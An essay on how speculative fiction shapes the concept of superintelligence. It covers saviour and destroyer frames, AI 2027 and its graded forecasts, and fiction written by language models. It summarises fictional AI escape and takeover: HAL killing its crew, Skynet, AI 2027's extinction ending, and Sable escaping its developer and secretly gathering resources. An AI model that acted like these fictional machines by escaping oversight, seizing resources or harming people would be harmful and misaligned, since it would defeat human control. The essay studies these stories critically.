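# Speculative Fiction as a Way of Rethinking Superintelligence, Including Fiction Written by Machines

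## Superintelligence and the two stories usually told about it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". Most writers take this definition from *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2014). A chess program that beats every human player is not a superintelligence, because it can do nothing else. The definition leaves open what the intellect consists of, whether it wants anything, and what it would do with its abilities.

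The idea is older than Bostrom's book. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "ultraintelligent machine" in a paper that later writers usually date to 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defines it as a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than people are, so it could design a better machine than itself, and that machine could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" (Vernor Vinge later made a related idea famous as the "singularity"). He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The argument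 also assumes that improvements do not become harder to find faster than the designers become cleverer.

Nobody has built such a machine, so nobody can check a description of one by observation, the way a biologist can check a description of an octopus. People who write about superintelligence can draw on arguments such as Good's and on the behaviour of much weaker systems, but they have to imagine the rest.

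Much of the imagining takes the form of speculative fiction, a term that writers define differently. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Speculative Fiction*, the first person known to use it was the reviewer M. F. Egan, who in 1899 applied it to *Looking Backward*, Edward Bellamy's novel about a man who wakes in the year 2000. In 1947 the novelist Robert Heinlein proposed it for stories that extrapolate from established science to "a new framework for human action". Margaret Atwood, according to a readers' guide from the publisher Penguin, uses the term only for things that could happen in our own world, while Ursula K. Le Guin used it for science fiction, fantasy and related genres.

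Atwood's rule is awkward for this subject because people dispute whether a superintelligence is possible, and a definition should not settle that dispute. In the wider sense, speculative fiction means stories set in worlds that differ from ours in some way the author has worked out, and science fiction is one part of it. A novel that follows how a computer that outthinks everyone affects the courts and schools clearly qualifies, while a love story with a clever robot in the background hardly does.

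### The two stories as frames

Two stories about superintelligence are much better known than any others. In one the machine rescues humanity, and in the other it destroys or enslaves humanity. They differ in more than their endings, and the concept of framing, from the study of news, helps to show how. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, described framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them "more salient" in a text, meaning easier to notice, understand and remember. The selection promotes up to four things: a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman's example was American foreign news during the cold war, which picked out a civil war abroad as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned their atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

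Here are the saviour story and the destroyer story in the same four terms.

| Function of the frame | Saviour story | Destroyer story |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Disease, poverty, war and other troubles that people have failed to end | People lose control of their future, and perhaps their lives |
| Cause | Human minds are too slow and too limited for the task | The machine resents or despises its makers, whose pride led them to build it |
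| Moral judgement | Building the machine is a duty, and delay costs lives | Building the machine is hubris, and the machine is an enemy |
| Remedy | Build it soon and take its advice | Never build it; failing that, fight it or switch it off |

The columns are composites, and few novels or films fill every cell, which Entman did not require of a frame either. Good comes close to the left-hand column when he opens his paper with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Good (1962) had already imagined medicine making "giant strides every month" once machines could design their successors. Human scientists would take a back seat, and the machines, if properly motivated, would offer useful political and economic suggestions. But Good's worry about docility, which appears in the same paper as the survival claim, belongs to the right-hand column.

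The split between rescue and ruin also appears outside fiction. When Bostrom reported a survey of experts on the long-term effects of human-level AI, he described his own outlook as "more polarized" than theirs. He thought an extremely good or an extremely bad outcome somewhat more likely than a balanced one. If he is right, the familiar stories have roughly the right range of endings, and any criticism of them has to concern something other than how they end.

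Even if people care most about the ending, the rest of the table matters because a description can change a decision when the facts stay the same. Entman cites an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those asked, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same options in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme, only 22 per cent chose it.

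However, both descriptions in the experiment were of the same two programmes, whereas the stories about superintelligence do not describe a fixed set of facts. The experiment shows that a frame can sway a choice, but it does not measure how strongly these particular frames do so. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced the audience.

Rival frames can also leave out the same things. Entman describes how American political leaders, before the Gulf War of 1991, debated whether to go to war at once or to try sanctions first and probably go to war later. Neither camp proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat it as news. The saviour and destroyer stories have a similar gap. They disagree in every row of the table, but both usually assume a single machine that acts while humanity waits to learn its fate. Comparing the two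 stories does not prompt a reader to ask whether there might be many such machines, or whether people might go on making decisions after the machines arrive.

### Changing one entry

Reframing means replacing one frame with another, which suggests different questions and remedies. It can begin with a single cell of the table, such as the cause in the destroyer story, which is normally the machine's malice. The Singularity Institute, an American research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected that cause under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". It attributed to science fiction the idea that AI systems would spontaneously come to resent their low status, as a primate might. It argued that the more plausible danger is that an AI may have other uses for the scarce resources people need to live. The physicist Stephen Hawking made the same point with the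 example of an engineer who bears ants no ill will but floods their anthill while building a hydroelectric dam.

If malice is the cause, it makes sense to ask whether the machine will become conscious, whether it feels ill-treated, and how its makers would notice that it had begun to hate them. Kinder treatment or a good weapon might help. If the cause is indifference, the machine's feelings are no longer relevant, and the useful questions are what goal the designers gave it, how much energy and material it would consume in pursuing that goal, and whether the goal takes account of everything people need. Kinder treatment would not help, because the machine holds no grudge. The designers have to get the goal right before anyone switches the machine on. If they are careless, the blame falls on them, since the story no longer has a villain.

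Changing one entry has changed two others, but the problem remains that people lose control and may die. A sceptic could fairly call this a repair of the destroyer story rather than an alternative to it. On Entman's terms it is a different frame, because the diagnosis and the treatment have both changed, but a reader who considers only the ending will see the same story. The institute also reached its version by argument, and wrote that it was interested in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". The example therefore shows that people can reframe superintelligence, but leaves open whether they need fiction to do it.

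### Where the stories come from

Both stories predate any machine that could have inspired them. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which drew on an article he had published in 1863, describes a people who ban machinery for fear of what it might become. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) gave science fiction the word "robot", from a Slavonic word for forced labour, and its artificial workers rise up and kill most of humanity. Isaac Asimov wrote against this pattern, which he named the Frankenstein complex. His robots obey three laws that put human safety first, and Multivac, the giant computer in many of his stories, often comes to govern the world and does it well. He did much to shape the saviour story. Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) returned to the destroyer story with a quieter killer, the ship's computer HAL 9000, which decides that the crew are endangering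 the mission and murders most of them. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity, and the film's title has become shorthand for the destroyer story.

Researchers and storytellers borrowed from each other for much of this time. In 1951 Turing expected machines to take control at some stage, and he referred his audience to *Erewhon*. Good, who defined the ultraintelligent machine, found it curious that people so seldom discussed controlling one outside science fiction, and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. Kubrick then consulted Good for the film that made HAL famous, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Journalists also borrowed from stories. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, introduced *Fortune* readers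 to artificial intelligence through the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster.

This traffic makes it believable that fiction has shaped the concept of superintelligence. It is also a reason for caution, because a researcher's agreement with a film may not be independent evidence.

### Programs that learn from stories

Since 2020 some writers and researchers have used language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write speculative fiction. A language model has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Given the words "The robot opened the", it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, high for "door" and low for "Tuesday". To write a story, it picks one of the likelier options, adds it to the text and predicts again until the story is finished.

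Developers usually build such a model in two stages, starting with pretraining. In this stage, the model goes through books, websites and other documents, predicting the next piece of text at each point. The training procedure compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to make the true continuation slightly more probable. After an enormous number of these corrections, the model can continue almost any kind of text, but it is not yet much use as an assistant. It may well respond to a question with five more questions, because questions often come in lists.

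In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want and reward answers that people or other programs rate highly, until the model answers questions, follows instructions and declines certain requests. Post-training builds on what the model learned before and does not erase it.

Text on this scale includes novels, fan fiction, film scripts and plot summaries as well as encyclopaedias and research papers. During pretraining, a correct prediction counts for as much in a novel about a robot uprising as in a chemistry textbook. A capable model learns to tell novels from textbooks, because they continue differently, but it also learns how machines in novels tend to behave. When somebody asks it for a story about a superintelligence, it draws on text that contains many machines like Skynet and Multivac.

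Three questions remain. Can speculative fiction change the concept of superintelligence, as the switch from malice to indifference did, or does it only illustrate conclusions reached by other means? Can machines write fiction that changes the concept when they learned to write from the stories it would have to replace? And what can go wrong? Readers may treat an invented event as evidence, and a model may pick up habits from the fictional machines in its training text. Critics concerned with politics add that stories about an all-powerful machine draw attention away from the companies that build and sell real machines.

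## How a fictional future differs from a forecast

A forecaster presents a statement about the future as true or probable, while a novelist can describe the same events, even in the same words, without making that claim. If an intelligence agency had predicted in 1949 that a totalitarian party would rule Britain by 1984, it would have been wrong. George Orwell's novel Nineteen Eighty-Four described such a future, but readers did not generally conclude that he had made a mistake when the year passed without Big Brother.

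### Scoring a forecast

Because a forecaster makes a claim, other people can check it. For questions with a yes-or-no answer they often use the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. In its usual form, the score for one event is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance that a company will release a certain AI model this year. If the company does not release it, she scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. If it does, she scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Somebody who answers "50 per cent" to everything scores 0.25 each time, so 0.09 is better than a shrug and 0.49 is worse.

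Events with a 30 per cent chance happen three times in ten, so a single score of 0.49 does not show that a forecast of 30 per cent was wrong. A fair judge averages scores over many forecasts. Averaging also gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. A forecaster who believes 30 per cent and says so should expect a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she says 10 per cent to sound decisive, she should expect a worse score of 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25. In general, someone who believes q and states p should expect (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q.

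Forecasts can help settle arguments because they can be checked against what happens. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of events with what several groups had expected. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, as did Todd's own forecasts from March 2025, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd could not have included novelists in the comparison because they had made no forecasts to check.

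### What "true in the story" means

Readers' claims about novels and films can still be right or wrong. For example, it is true that HAL murders most of the crew in *2001*, even though HAL never existed.

The philosopher Kendall Walton explained this through children's games in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990). If some children agree that tree stumps are bears, a stump deep in a thicket is a bear in their game even if none of them has noticed it. A child who says the thicket has no bears is mistaken. Walton called the stump a prop and thought novels and films work the same way. The text determines what readers who play along should imagine, though they need not believe it, and whatever they should imagine is true in the story.

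David Lewis's "Truth in Fiction" (1978) deals with what is true in a story even though the author leaves it out. Arthur Conan Doyle did not need to write that Sherlock Holmes lives nearer to Paddington station than to Waterloo. It is true in the stories because Holmes lives in Baker Street, which is nearer to Paddington in the real London. Lewis considers the possible worlds in which somebody tells the story as known fact, and picks out those that otherwise differ least from ours. What holds in those worlds is true in the story. In his second version, readers fill the gaps with what the author's community generally believed, whether or not those beliefs were correct.

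The second version matters for stories about superintelligence because nobody has facts about one to fill the gaps. Readers have to use what people around the author assumed about thinking machines, such as that there would be only one, so an assumption can be part of a story even if the author never wrote it down. However carefully a reader works out what Skynet would do next, the result is true of *The Terminator*, and a claim about real military networks needs other support.

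Authors can use a story to make a claim about the real world. Orwell wrote in 1949 that he did not think the society in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* would necessarily arrive, but that something resembling it could. Saying that something could happen is a much weaker claim than a forecast.

### Texts that claim only that something could happen

Professional planners make claims of about this strength. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, wrote imaginary accounts of how a war might start and how each side might respond. He called them scenarios, a word from the film business, and used them to draw attention to causes and to the moments when somebody has to decide. The oil company Shell adopted the technique. Before the oil crisis of 1973, its planner Pierre Wack had managers work through a future in which the producing countries held back supply and the price jumped.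 Shell's planners set several futures side by side, usually without probabilities, and asked managers what they would do in each. Nobody can compute a Brier score for scenarios without probabilities, but a set of scenarios can still fail if one of the steps is impossible or if the future that arrives is not in the set.

A thought experiment commits its author to even less about the future. Galileo asked what would happen if somebody tied a light stone to a heavy one. If heavier things fall faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair is heavier than either stone alone, so it should also fall faster than both. The theory contradicts itself, which Galileo could show without dropping any stones. The philosopher John Norton holds that every thought experiment is an argument that its author could have written out without the imagined scene. Lewis gave the scene a larger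 role, suggesting in a later postscript that if people doubt whether a beggar could be dignified, a sufficiently full story about such a beggar might prove that it is possible.

*Thought Experiments in Design Fiction for Visualization* (2024) describes design fiction as a combination of speculative design and storytelling that pictures future technologies and how people would use them, with thought experiments as a basic part of the method. For example, a designer might write the instruction manual for an imaginary robot nurse. To write the page about the off switch, the designer would have to decide whether the patient may use it, but would not be predicting that any hospital will buy the robot.

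### Running experiments on an invented future

In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, a paper in *Nature*, the behavioural scientists Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose simulating imagined future technologies and measuring how people behave with them. The proposal responds to a familiar problem, that a technology is easiest to steer when it is new, which is also when people know least about its effects.

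The experimenters choose a technology that is close to working and a narrow question about it. They build a simulation, assign participants to versions of the future that differ in one controlled respect, and record what the participants do as well as what they say. The result is the difference between the groups. In work the three published between 2016 and 2018, participants considered self-driving cars that could not avoid hitting somebody. Different participants heard about different hypothetical regulations, and the researchers recorded whether they would support the government and whether they would buy the car. As citizens, people wanted cars that save as many lives as possible, but as customers they wanted cars that protect the passengers. A related online study, the Moral Machine, collected more than 40 million decisions.

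The simulation can be a paragraph of text, a picture, a virtual-reality scene or a staged event. In one staged study, participants took orders from a humanoid robot boss while hidden experimenters controlled its decisions. The most elaborate simulations are purpose-built habitats where volunteers live as if on Mars.

Rahwan and colleagues object to purely narrative prediction because futures researchers mostly build their scenarios on expert intuition, without measured behaviour or a control group. An experimenter can count how many office workers obey a robot manager instead of asserting, as a novelist might, that they would. They also point out that a bare description leaves gaps, which some participants will fill with science fiction they happen to know. This is an instance of Lewis's second rule, and here it causes a problem for experimenters. *Science Fiction Science*, Rahwan's web page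 for the project, however, describes the method as a complement to hard science fiction and expert panels, and lists avoiding "pseudo-precision" in policy debates among the project's aims.

Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can go wrong. Participants may misjudge how they would behave in an unfamiliar future. The real technology may also turn out differently. Twenty years ago, researchers asked people how they felt about nanotechnology that boosts the mind, but nanotechnology developed in a different direction. Society may change in the meantime too, as when the COVID-19 pandemic made care robots more acceptable. A commentary on the blog Naked Capitalism objected that experimenters generally do not know in advance which questions to ask, and predicted that the method would remain more narrative than its advocates would like. The objection seems right about the choice of question,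 which experimenters make before there is any control group. Rahwan and colleagues themselves suggest taking topics from futures studies.

Superintelligence is a very poor topic for this method. Rahwan and colleagues advise experimenters to choose technologies that exist at least as small prototypes, and whose effects appear quickly and do not change everything at once. As an example of what to avoid, they cite Ada Palmer's novel *Too Like the Lightning*, in which supersonic flying cars lead to the end of nation states. For AI, they recommend studying narrower applications, such as automated medical triage, over civilisation-changing scenarios. An experimenter can study whether patients accept a machine's advice, but the larger question of how superintelligence might change civilisation is left to forecasters and storytellers, and some of their forecasts and stories are hard to tell apart.

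### Three texts that are hard to place

Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" on the internet forum LessWrong in August 2021. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He presented the result as the most plausible path he could describe in such detail, but did not give the whole path a probability. A prediction would count as wrong if its year passed and nothing like it had happened. The story has almost no characters, so removing the plot would leave a dated list of claims about technology and politics that is just as easy to check.

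Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, concede that Kokotajlo's earlier post got many things wrong. They also credit it with predicting chain-of-thought reasoning (models that write out intermediate steps before answering), sweeping export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs, all more than a year before ChatGPT. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, thought that a reader who missed the date could take the post for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Neither assessment is independent, because Kokotajlo wrote the post and Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* with him.

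*AI 2027*, the sequel, is harder to classify. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a research group that published the scenario in April 2025. In it, an invented American company, OpenBrain, builds AI agents that speed up AI research, while a Chinese company, DeepCent, tries to catch up. During 2027 the story moves from fully automated programming to superintelligence. It has two endings, "race" and "slowdown". In one of them, the machines kill everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a summary of a *Guardian* report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3.

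The team wrote the story one period at a time, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 readers. Alexander then rewrote the text to make it engaging. The result uses a good deal of storytelling, but Kokotajlo and colleagues write that "our goal is predictive accuracy", which is not usually a novelist's goal.

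In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that matches people across the board), and that their median dates were somewhat later. Both can be true because the most likely year can fall before the median when the possible dates stretch far into the future. The introduction gives no probability for the story as a whole. An accurate figure would be tiny because every added event makes the whole story less likely, although readers tend to feel that added events make it more likely (the conjunction fallacy, discussed in a later section).

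The endings further complicate the distinction between fiction and forecast because they cannot both happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote the first without aiming for any particular ending, then added the second to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. They chose the second partly for what happens in it, as Shell's planners might have done, so it would be odd to call it a failed forecast. It is more reasonable to judge the early chapters as forecasts, since they give dates and figures.

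The central argument of AI 2027 does not depend on its plot. It is Good's argument about machines that design better machines, with a timetable added, and the writers published separate research on the main questions behind it. They think "painting the whole picture" in a story made them notice questions and connections they had missed. That is a plausible benefit to them, but it does not make what happens to OpenBrain, the story's fictional AI company, any more likely.

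The last of the three is a story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book of argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. Both are leading figures at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had once disclaimed storytelling. In the story, an AI called Sable escapes the control of the company that trained it, secretly gathers resources and eventually destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is not a prediction of how events would go. They think the outcome is easy to predict even though the route is hard to predict, much as a beginner playing a strong chess program cannot guess its moves but knows it will win.

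In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares put no probabilities on the steps taken by their fictional AI, Sable, so a step would not count as an error merely because real events took another course. The story is meant to show at least one route to disaster, for readers who cannot see how a program without hands could hurt anyone. A critic who found an impossible step would rule out only that route. Yudkowsky and Soares do assert the claim in the title with near certainty, and it would be false if somebody built a superintelligence by anything like present methods and people survived. Nobody has built one, so the claim cannot be tested yet, and if it is true, nobody would survive the test. Readers therefore have to judge the argument, which the book sets out before the story begins and which does not depend on Sable.

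El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, call the book's argument speculative and object that no existing system had been seen to improve itself autonomously. This objection would apply equally if the book had no story.

### How *AI 2027* has been doing

The AI Futures Project has graded its scenario several times. It checks whether events are roughly following the detailed path the scenario laid out, and then estimates how fast they are moving along it. A pace of 1 means events are on the scenario's schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving at half that speed.

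The AI Futures Project published the first grading, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), in February. It found that progress on the quantitative predictions was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, rising from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, whereas the scenario had valuations of that size in June. In the scenario, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but the graders estimated the real lead among American companies at two months or less.

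The headline figure depended on how the graders averaged. Averaging by category gave between 58 and 66 per cent. The 15 predictions taken individually had a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, but seven of them concerned computing power, and the graders did not want that subject to dominate. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote the post, added that newer data pointed to a figure closer to 75 per cent.

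In August 2026 AI Futures Project published a fuller update and put the pace of progress at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's. It called the chapter on mid-2026 "more of a miss". Unlike in the story, China had not merged its AI projects, and the leading American companies were probably less secure than the fictional OpenBrain. The largest error concerned public attention to AI, which had not increased in the chosen survey. The graders still thought AI was clearly more prominent than a year earlier, and they wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure.

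Three months later, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4 per cent chance to an acceleration that large by November. If METR is right, that forecast gets a Brier score of at least (0.04 − 1)² = 0.92, close to the worst possible. All the forecasters now think it likely that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development down.

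This is one measure, and the team has not regraded the whole scenario. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3, and Lifland and colleagues warned that they had written quickly and might have made mistakes. Still, the swing is large, since in January the same group had moved autonomous programming to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034, as Antena 3 reported. Forecasters revise like this because their predictions can be wrong, whereas Orwell's novel did not need revising once 1984 had passed.

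The pace figure treats a missed prediction as a delay, a weakness that a Brier score does not have. This suits revenue, which can reach a given level late, but not the merger of China's AI projects, which may never happen. The group also grades its own predictions, though it publishes them and the results in a spreadsheet so that others can disagree. One outside assessment, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), credited the scenario with predicting the uneven success of AI agents, which had disappointed as consumer products while advancing quickly in research and coding.

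Other readers objected to the form itself. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of AI companies, dismissed *AI 2027* as a work of fiction and some of its conclusions as science-fiction nonsense, again according to Antena 3. "Fiction" is the wrong description of the whole text, because it makes predictions that can be measured, and events have been found to be running at 75 per cent of the predicted pace. The description does fit OpenBrain, and arguably the slowdown ending. A better objection is that *AI 2027* presents its vivid parts and its checkable parts in the same prose, so a reader who finds the story gripping may trust the forecast more because of it. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane add that projections such as *AI 2027* rely on sometimes vague definitions. Vagueness is a serious flaw in a forecast, as the trouble over public attention shows,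 but hardly a flaw in a novel.

### A test for the reader

One text can contain several kinds of claim, so it is better to test individual sentences than whole books. A reader can test a statement about the future by asking what its author would have to withdraw if the event it describes did not happen.

| If it does not happen, the author must | The statement is | A critic should look for |
|---|---|---|
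| Admit an error, or accept a worse score | A forecast | A probability, a date, and the author's record on other forecasts |
| Withdraw nothing, unless it could not have happened | A scenario or a claim of possibility | An impossible step, or an important future left out |
| Withdraw nothing, unless the reasoning fails | A thought experiment | A false premise or a bad inference |
| Withdraw nothing at all | Fiction | Whatever one looks for in a novel |

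In *AI 2027*, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue by 2026. The company's name belongs in the bottom row of the table because the authors say they invented it to avoid singling anyone out. The revenue figure belongs in the top row because they offered it as a guess about whichever real company was in front, and they check that guess. The slowdown ending fits best in the second row.

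Recommendations should be judged differently from forecasts. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it called "the least bad plan we currently know of". If governments ignore the plan, 2040 will look nothing like it, but the plan may still have been good. *AI 2027*, by contrast, explicitly says it is not a recommendation.

The test depends on the author answering honestly, and it is tempting to call a text a forecast if it comes true and a story if it does not. Readers can avoid this problem by relying on what the author wrote before the event. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that they wanted later readers to be able to judge who had been right, so readers may hold them to their dates. Yudkowsky and Soares said in advance that they were not predicting Sable's route but stood by the ending, so it is fair to judge them only on the ending.

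## The argument for fiction, and the problem of depicting a greater mind

Fiction is not tested against events the way forecasts are, so anyone who recommends it as a way of thinking about superintelligence has to explain what it contributes. The case for it rests on four premises.

1. Nobody has a superintelligence to study, so people build their concept of one from borrowed pictures.
2. The pictures in common use are few, and they share assumptions.
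3. Fiction can work out other pictures in enough detail for readers to examine them.
4. Examining those pictures can improve the concept.

If all four premises are true, fiction can improve the way people think about superintelligence. This does not mean that fiction is the only or best method, and people with a better concept of superintelligence may still make bad forecasts. The third premise is the hardest to defend because it requires authors to depict a mind greater than their own.

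### Where the concept comes from

The first premise was safer in the 1960s, when Good had no capable machines to look at. Researchers can now measure what AI systems do, so a sceptic may reply that the concept should rest on those measurements rather than on fictional machines such as HAL. The evidence has already corrected the common picture of a thinking machine as good at everything. Brown notes in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* (2026) that the abilities of today's language models do not line up with human ones, a pattern called jaggedness.

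But a fact about present systems is evidence about superintelligence only if we assume that the same feature will carry over. Jaggedness might disappear as systems improve, or it might persist in a machine that outthinks people almost everywhere. We can't tell which from the measurements, and people tend to fill the gap with a picture, as they do even for machines that exist. Ed Finn, who founded the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, complained in Issues in Science and Technology (2025) that public debate still relies on phrases such as "digital assistant" and "glorified autocomplete". He suggested that a language model might be more like a forest or a flock of starlings, a large system that the user only partly perceives. The first premise therefore still holds in a weaker form, since people now need pictures less than they did before.

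The usual objection to the second premise is that science fiction is much more varied than its famous films. In *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (Classics of Science Fiction, 2025), James Wallace Harris lists several works in which the superior mind is human. In Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, an operation turns a cognitively disabled janitor into a genius. Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain* is about people engineered to need less sleep, who spend the extra hours learning and getting ahead. Neither book has a saviour or a destroyer. A defender of the premise can answer that it concerns the pictures people actually use, and that a novel nobody remembers during the debate does not supply one. This is fair, but if good alternatives already exist, people may need to read more fiction rather than write more.

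Counting plots may also miss assumptions that stories share. In *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents*, the science-fiction writer traces one such assumption, that progress runs along a line that continues past humans, using J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), which critics generally consider the first novel about superhuman intelligence. For centuries Europeans had pictured creation as a ladder of fixed ranks, with humans between the animals and the angels. Darwin described evolution as branching, but most people understood it as progress along a line. Chiang thinks a writer could only then imagine a point further along the line that was more than human without being supernatural. Psychologists were devising the first intelligence tests at about the same time, which gave the line a scale.

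Writers who otherwise disagree still tend to put ants, people and superintelligence on this one scale. Chiang points out that some cognitive scientists now avoid the word "intelligence" and study narrower abilities, such as attentional control. A jagged system, far ahead of people at one task and behind them at another, also has no single place on the scale. The writers' shared use of the scale supports the second premise better than a count of killer robots would. Finn and his colleagues found less uniformity when they classified the AI systems in contemporary science fiction, but mainly because the fiction was vague about so much, including who owned the systems and how far their operations extended.

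### What a story adds

The best-known account of how science fiction makes readers think comes from the literary scholar Darko Suvin, whose *Metamorphoses of Science Fiction* (1979) calls it the literature of cognitive estrangement. The writer introduces a novum, an invented novelty, and reasons out the rest of the world from it. This makes familiar things look strange, and readers learn from the strangeness because they can follow the reasoning. In Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Left Hand of Darkness* (1969), the novum is a people without fixed sexes, any of whom may bear a child, so a king can be pregnant. Readers startled by this discover an assumption about kings they had not noticed.

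In *The epistemic value of speculative fiction*, De Smedt and De Cruz (2015) compare such novels with philosophers' thought experiments. Both draw on the everyday ability to imagine what would happen if something were different. But a philosopher's example usually leaves out everything except the point at issue. People do much the same when they imagine events decades away, though they picture next week in practical detail. De Smedt and De Cruz think speculative fiction can be far-fetched and detailed at once. In Joe Haldeman's *The Forever War*, soldiers who have been away for a few months find that centuries have passed on Earth. They have to cope with unfamiliar food prices, sexual customs, medicine and even language.

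The same thing can happen to an idea about AI. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if future generations will run many simulations of minds like ours, we are probably living in one. Daniel Galouye had a similar idea in his 1964 novel *Simulacron-3*, but he also had to give the simulated people a maker, and he made the maker a sadist. This leads readers to ask what the operator of a simulation owes the people inside it, a question De Smedt and De Cruz do not find in Bostrom's paper. They add that philosophers tend to arrange a debate around a few opposed positions. People who argue about whether superintelligence will rescue or ruin us do the same.

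Finn calls the benefit "speculative specificity". An inventor can describe a device in general terms, but a storyteller has to decide who owns it, who pays for it and what happens if somebody mishandles it. Isaac Asimov and Frederik Pohl made a similar point when they asked science-fiction writers to foresee the traffic jam as well as the car. A novelist who puts a superintelligence in charge of a hospital has to know what it does when a patient's family and the finance department want different things. Once the answer is on the page, other people can dispute it. Finn compares this to describing a couch, which lets everyone who has read the story argue about where it should go.

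Detail makes a fictional scenario easier to examine, but it does not make it accurate. De Smedt and De Cruz discuss an episode of the television series *Battlestar Galactica* in which the leaders of a fleet destroy one of their own ships, with 1,345 passengers aboard, because they suspect that the enemy is tracking it. The pursuit stops, and 47,973 people survive. De Smedt and De Cruz say the decision turns out to be right on utilitarian grounds, but the pursuit stopped because a scriptwriter decided that it should. The original script also had the pilots see people aboard, but the network objected, and the broadcast version showed only ambiguous movement behind the portholes. The episode lets viewers feel how serious such a choice is, but that feeling depends partly on what was negotiated at the network.

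Suvin's account also raises a difficulty for fiction about superintelligence. He excluded fairy tales from science fiction because readers cannot work out from a magic ring what the rest of its world is like. A mind that no reader can understand might present the same problem, since it can do whatever the plot requires and the reader has no grounds for saying that it could not.

### "You can't write this story"

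Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, ran into the difficulty early in his career. After publishing "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee whose brain is linked to a large computer, he proposed a sequel about the first human to be amplified in this way. By his own account, reproduced in GreaterWrong's *Vinge's Law*, the magazine editor John W. Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

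Harris finds this silly. Campbell had published stories about space travel long before anyone went to space, and he had already printed A. E. van Vogt's *Slan*, a novel about superhumans. Harris argues that people cannot imagine being a dog but can study its senses and work out what it perceives. An author could likewise describe a greater mind by what it perceives and does.

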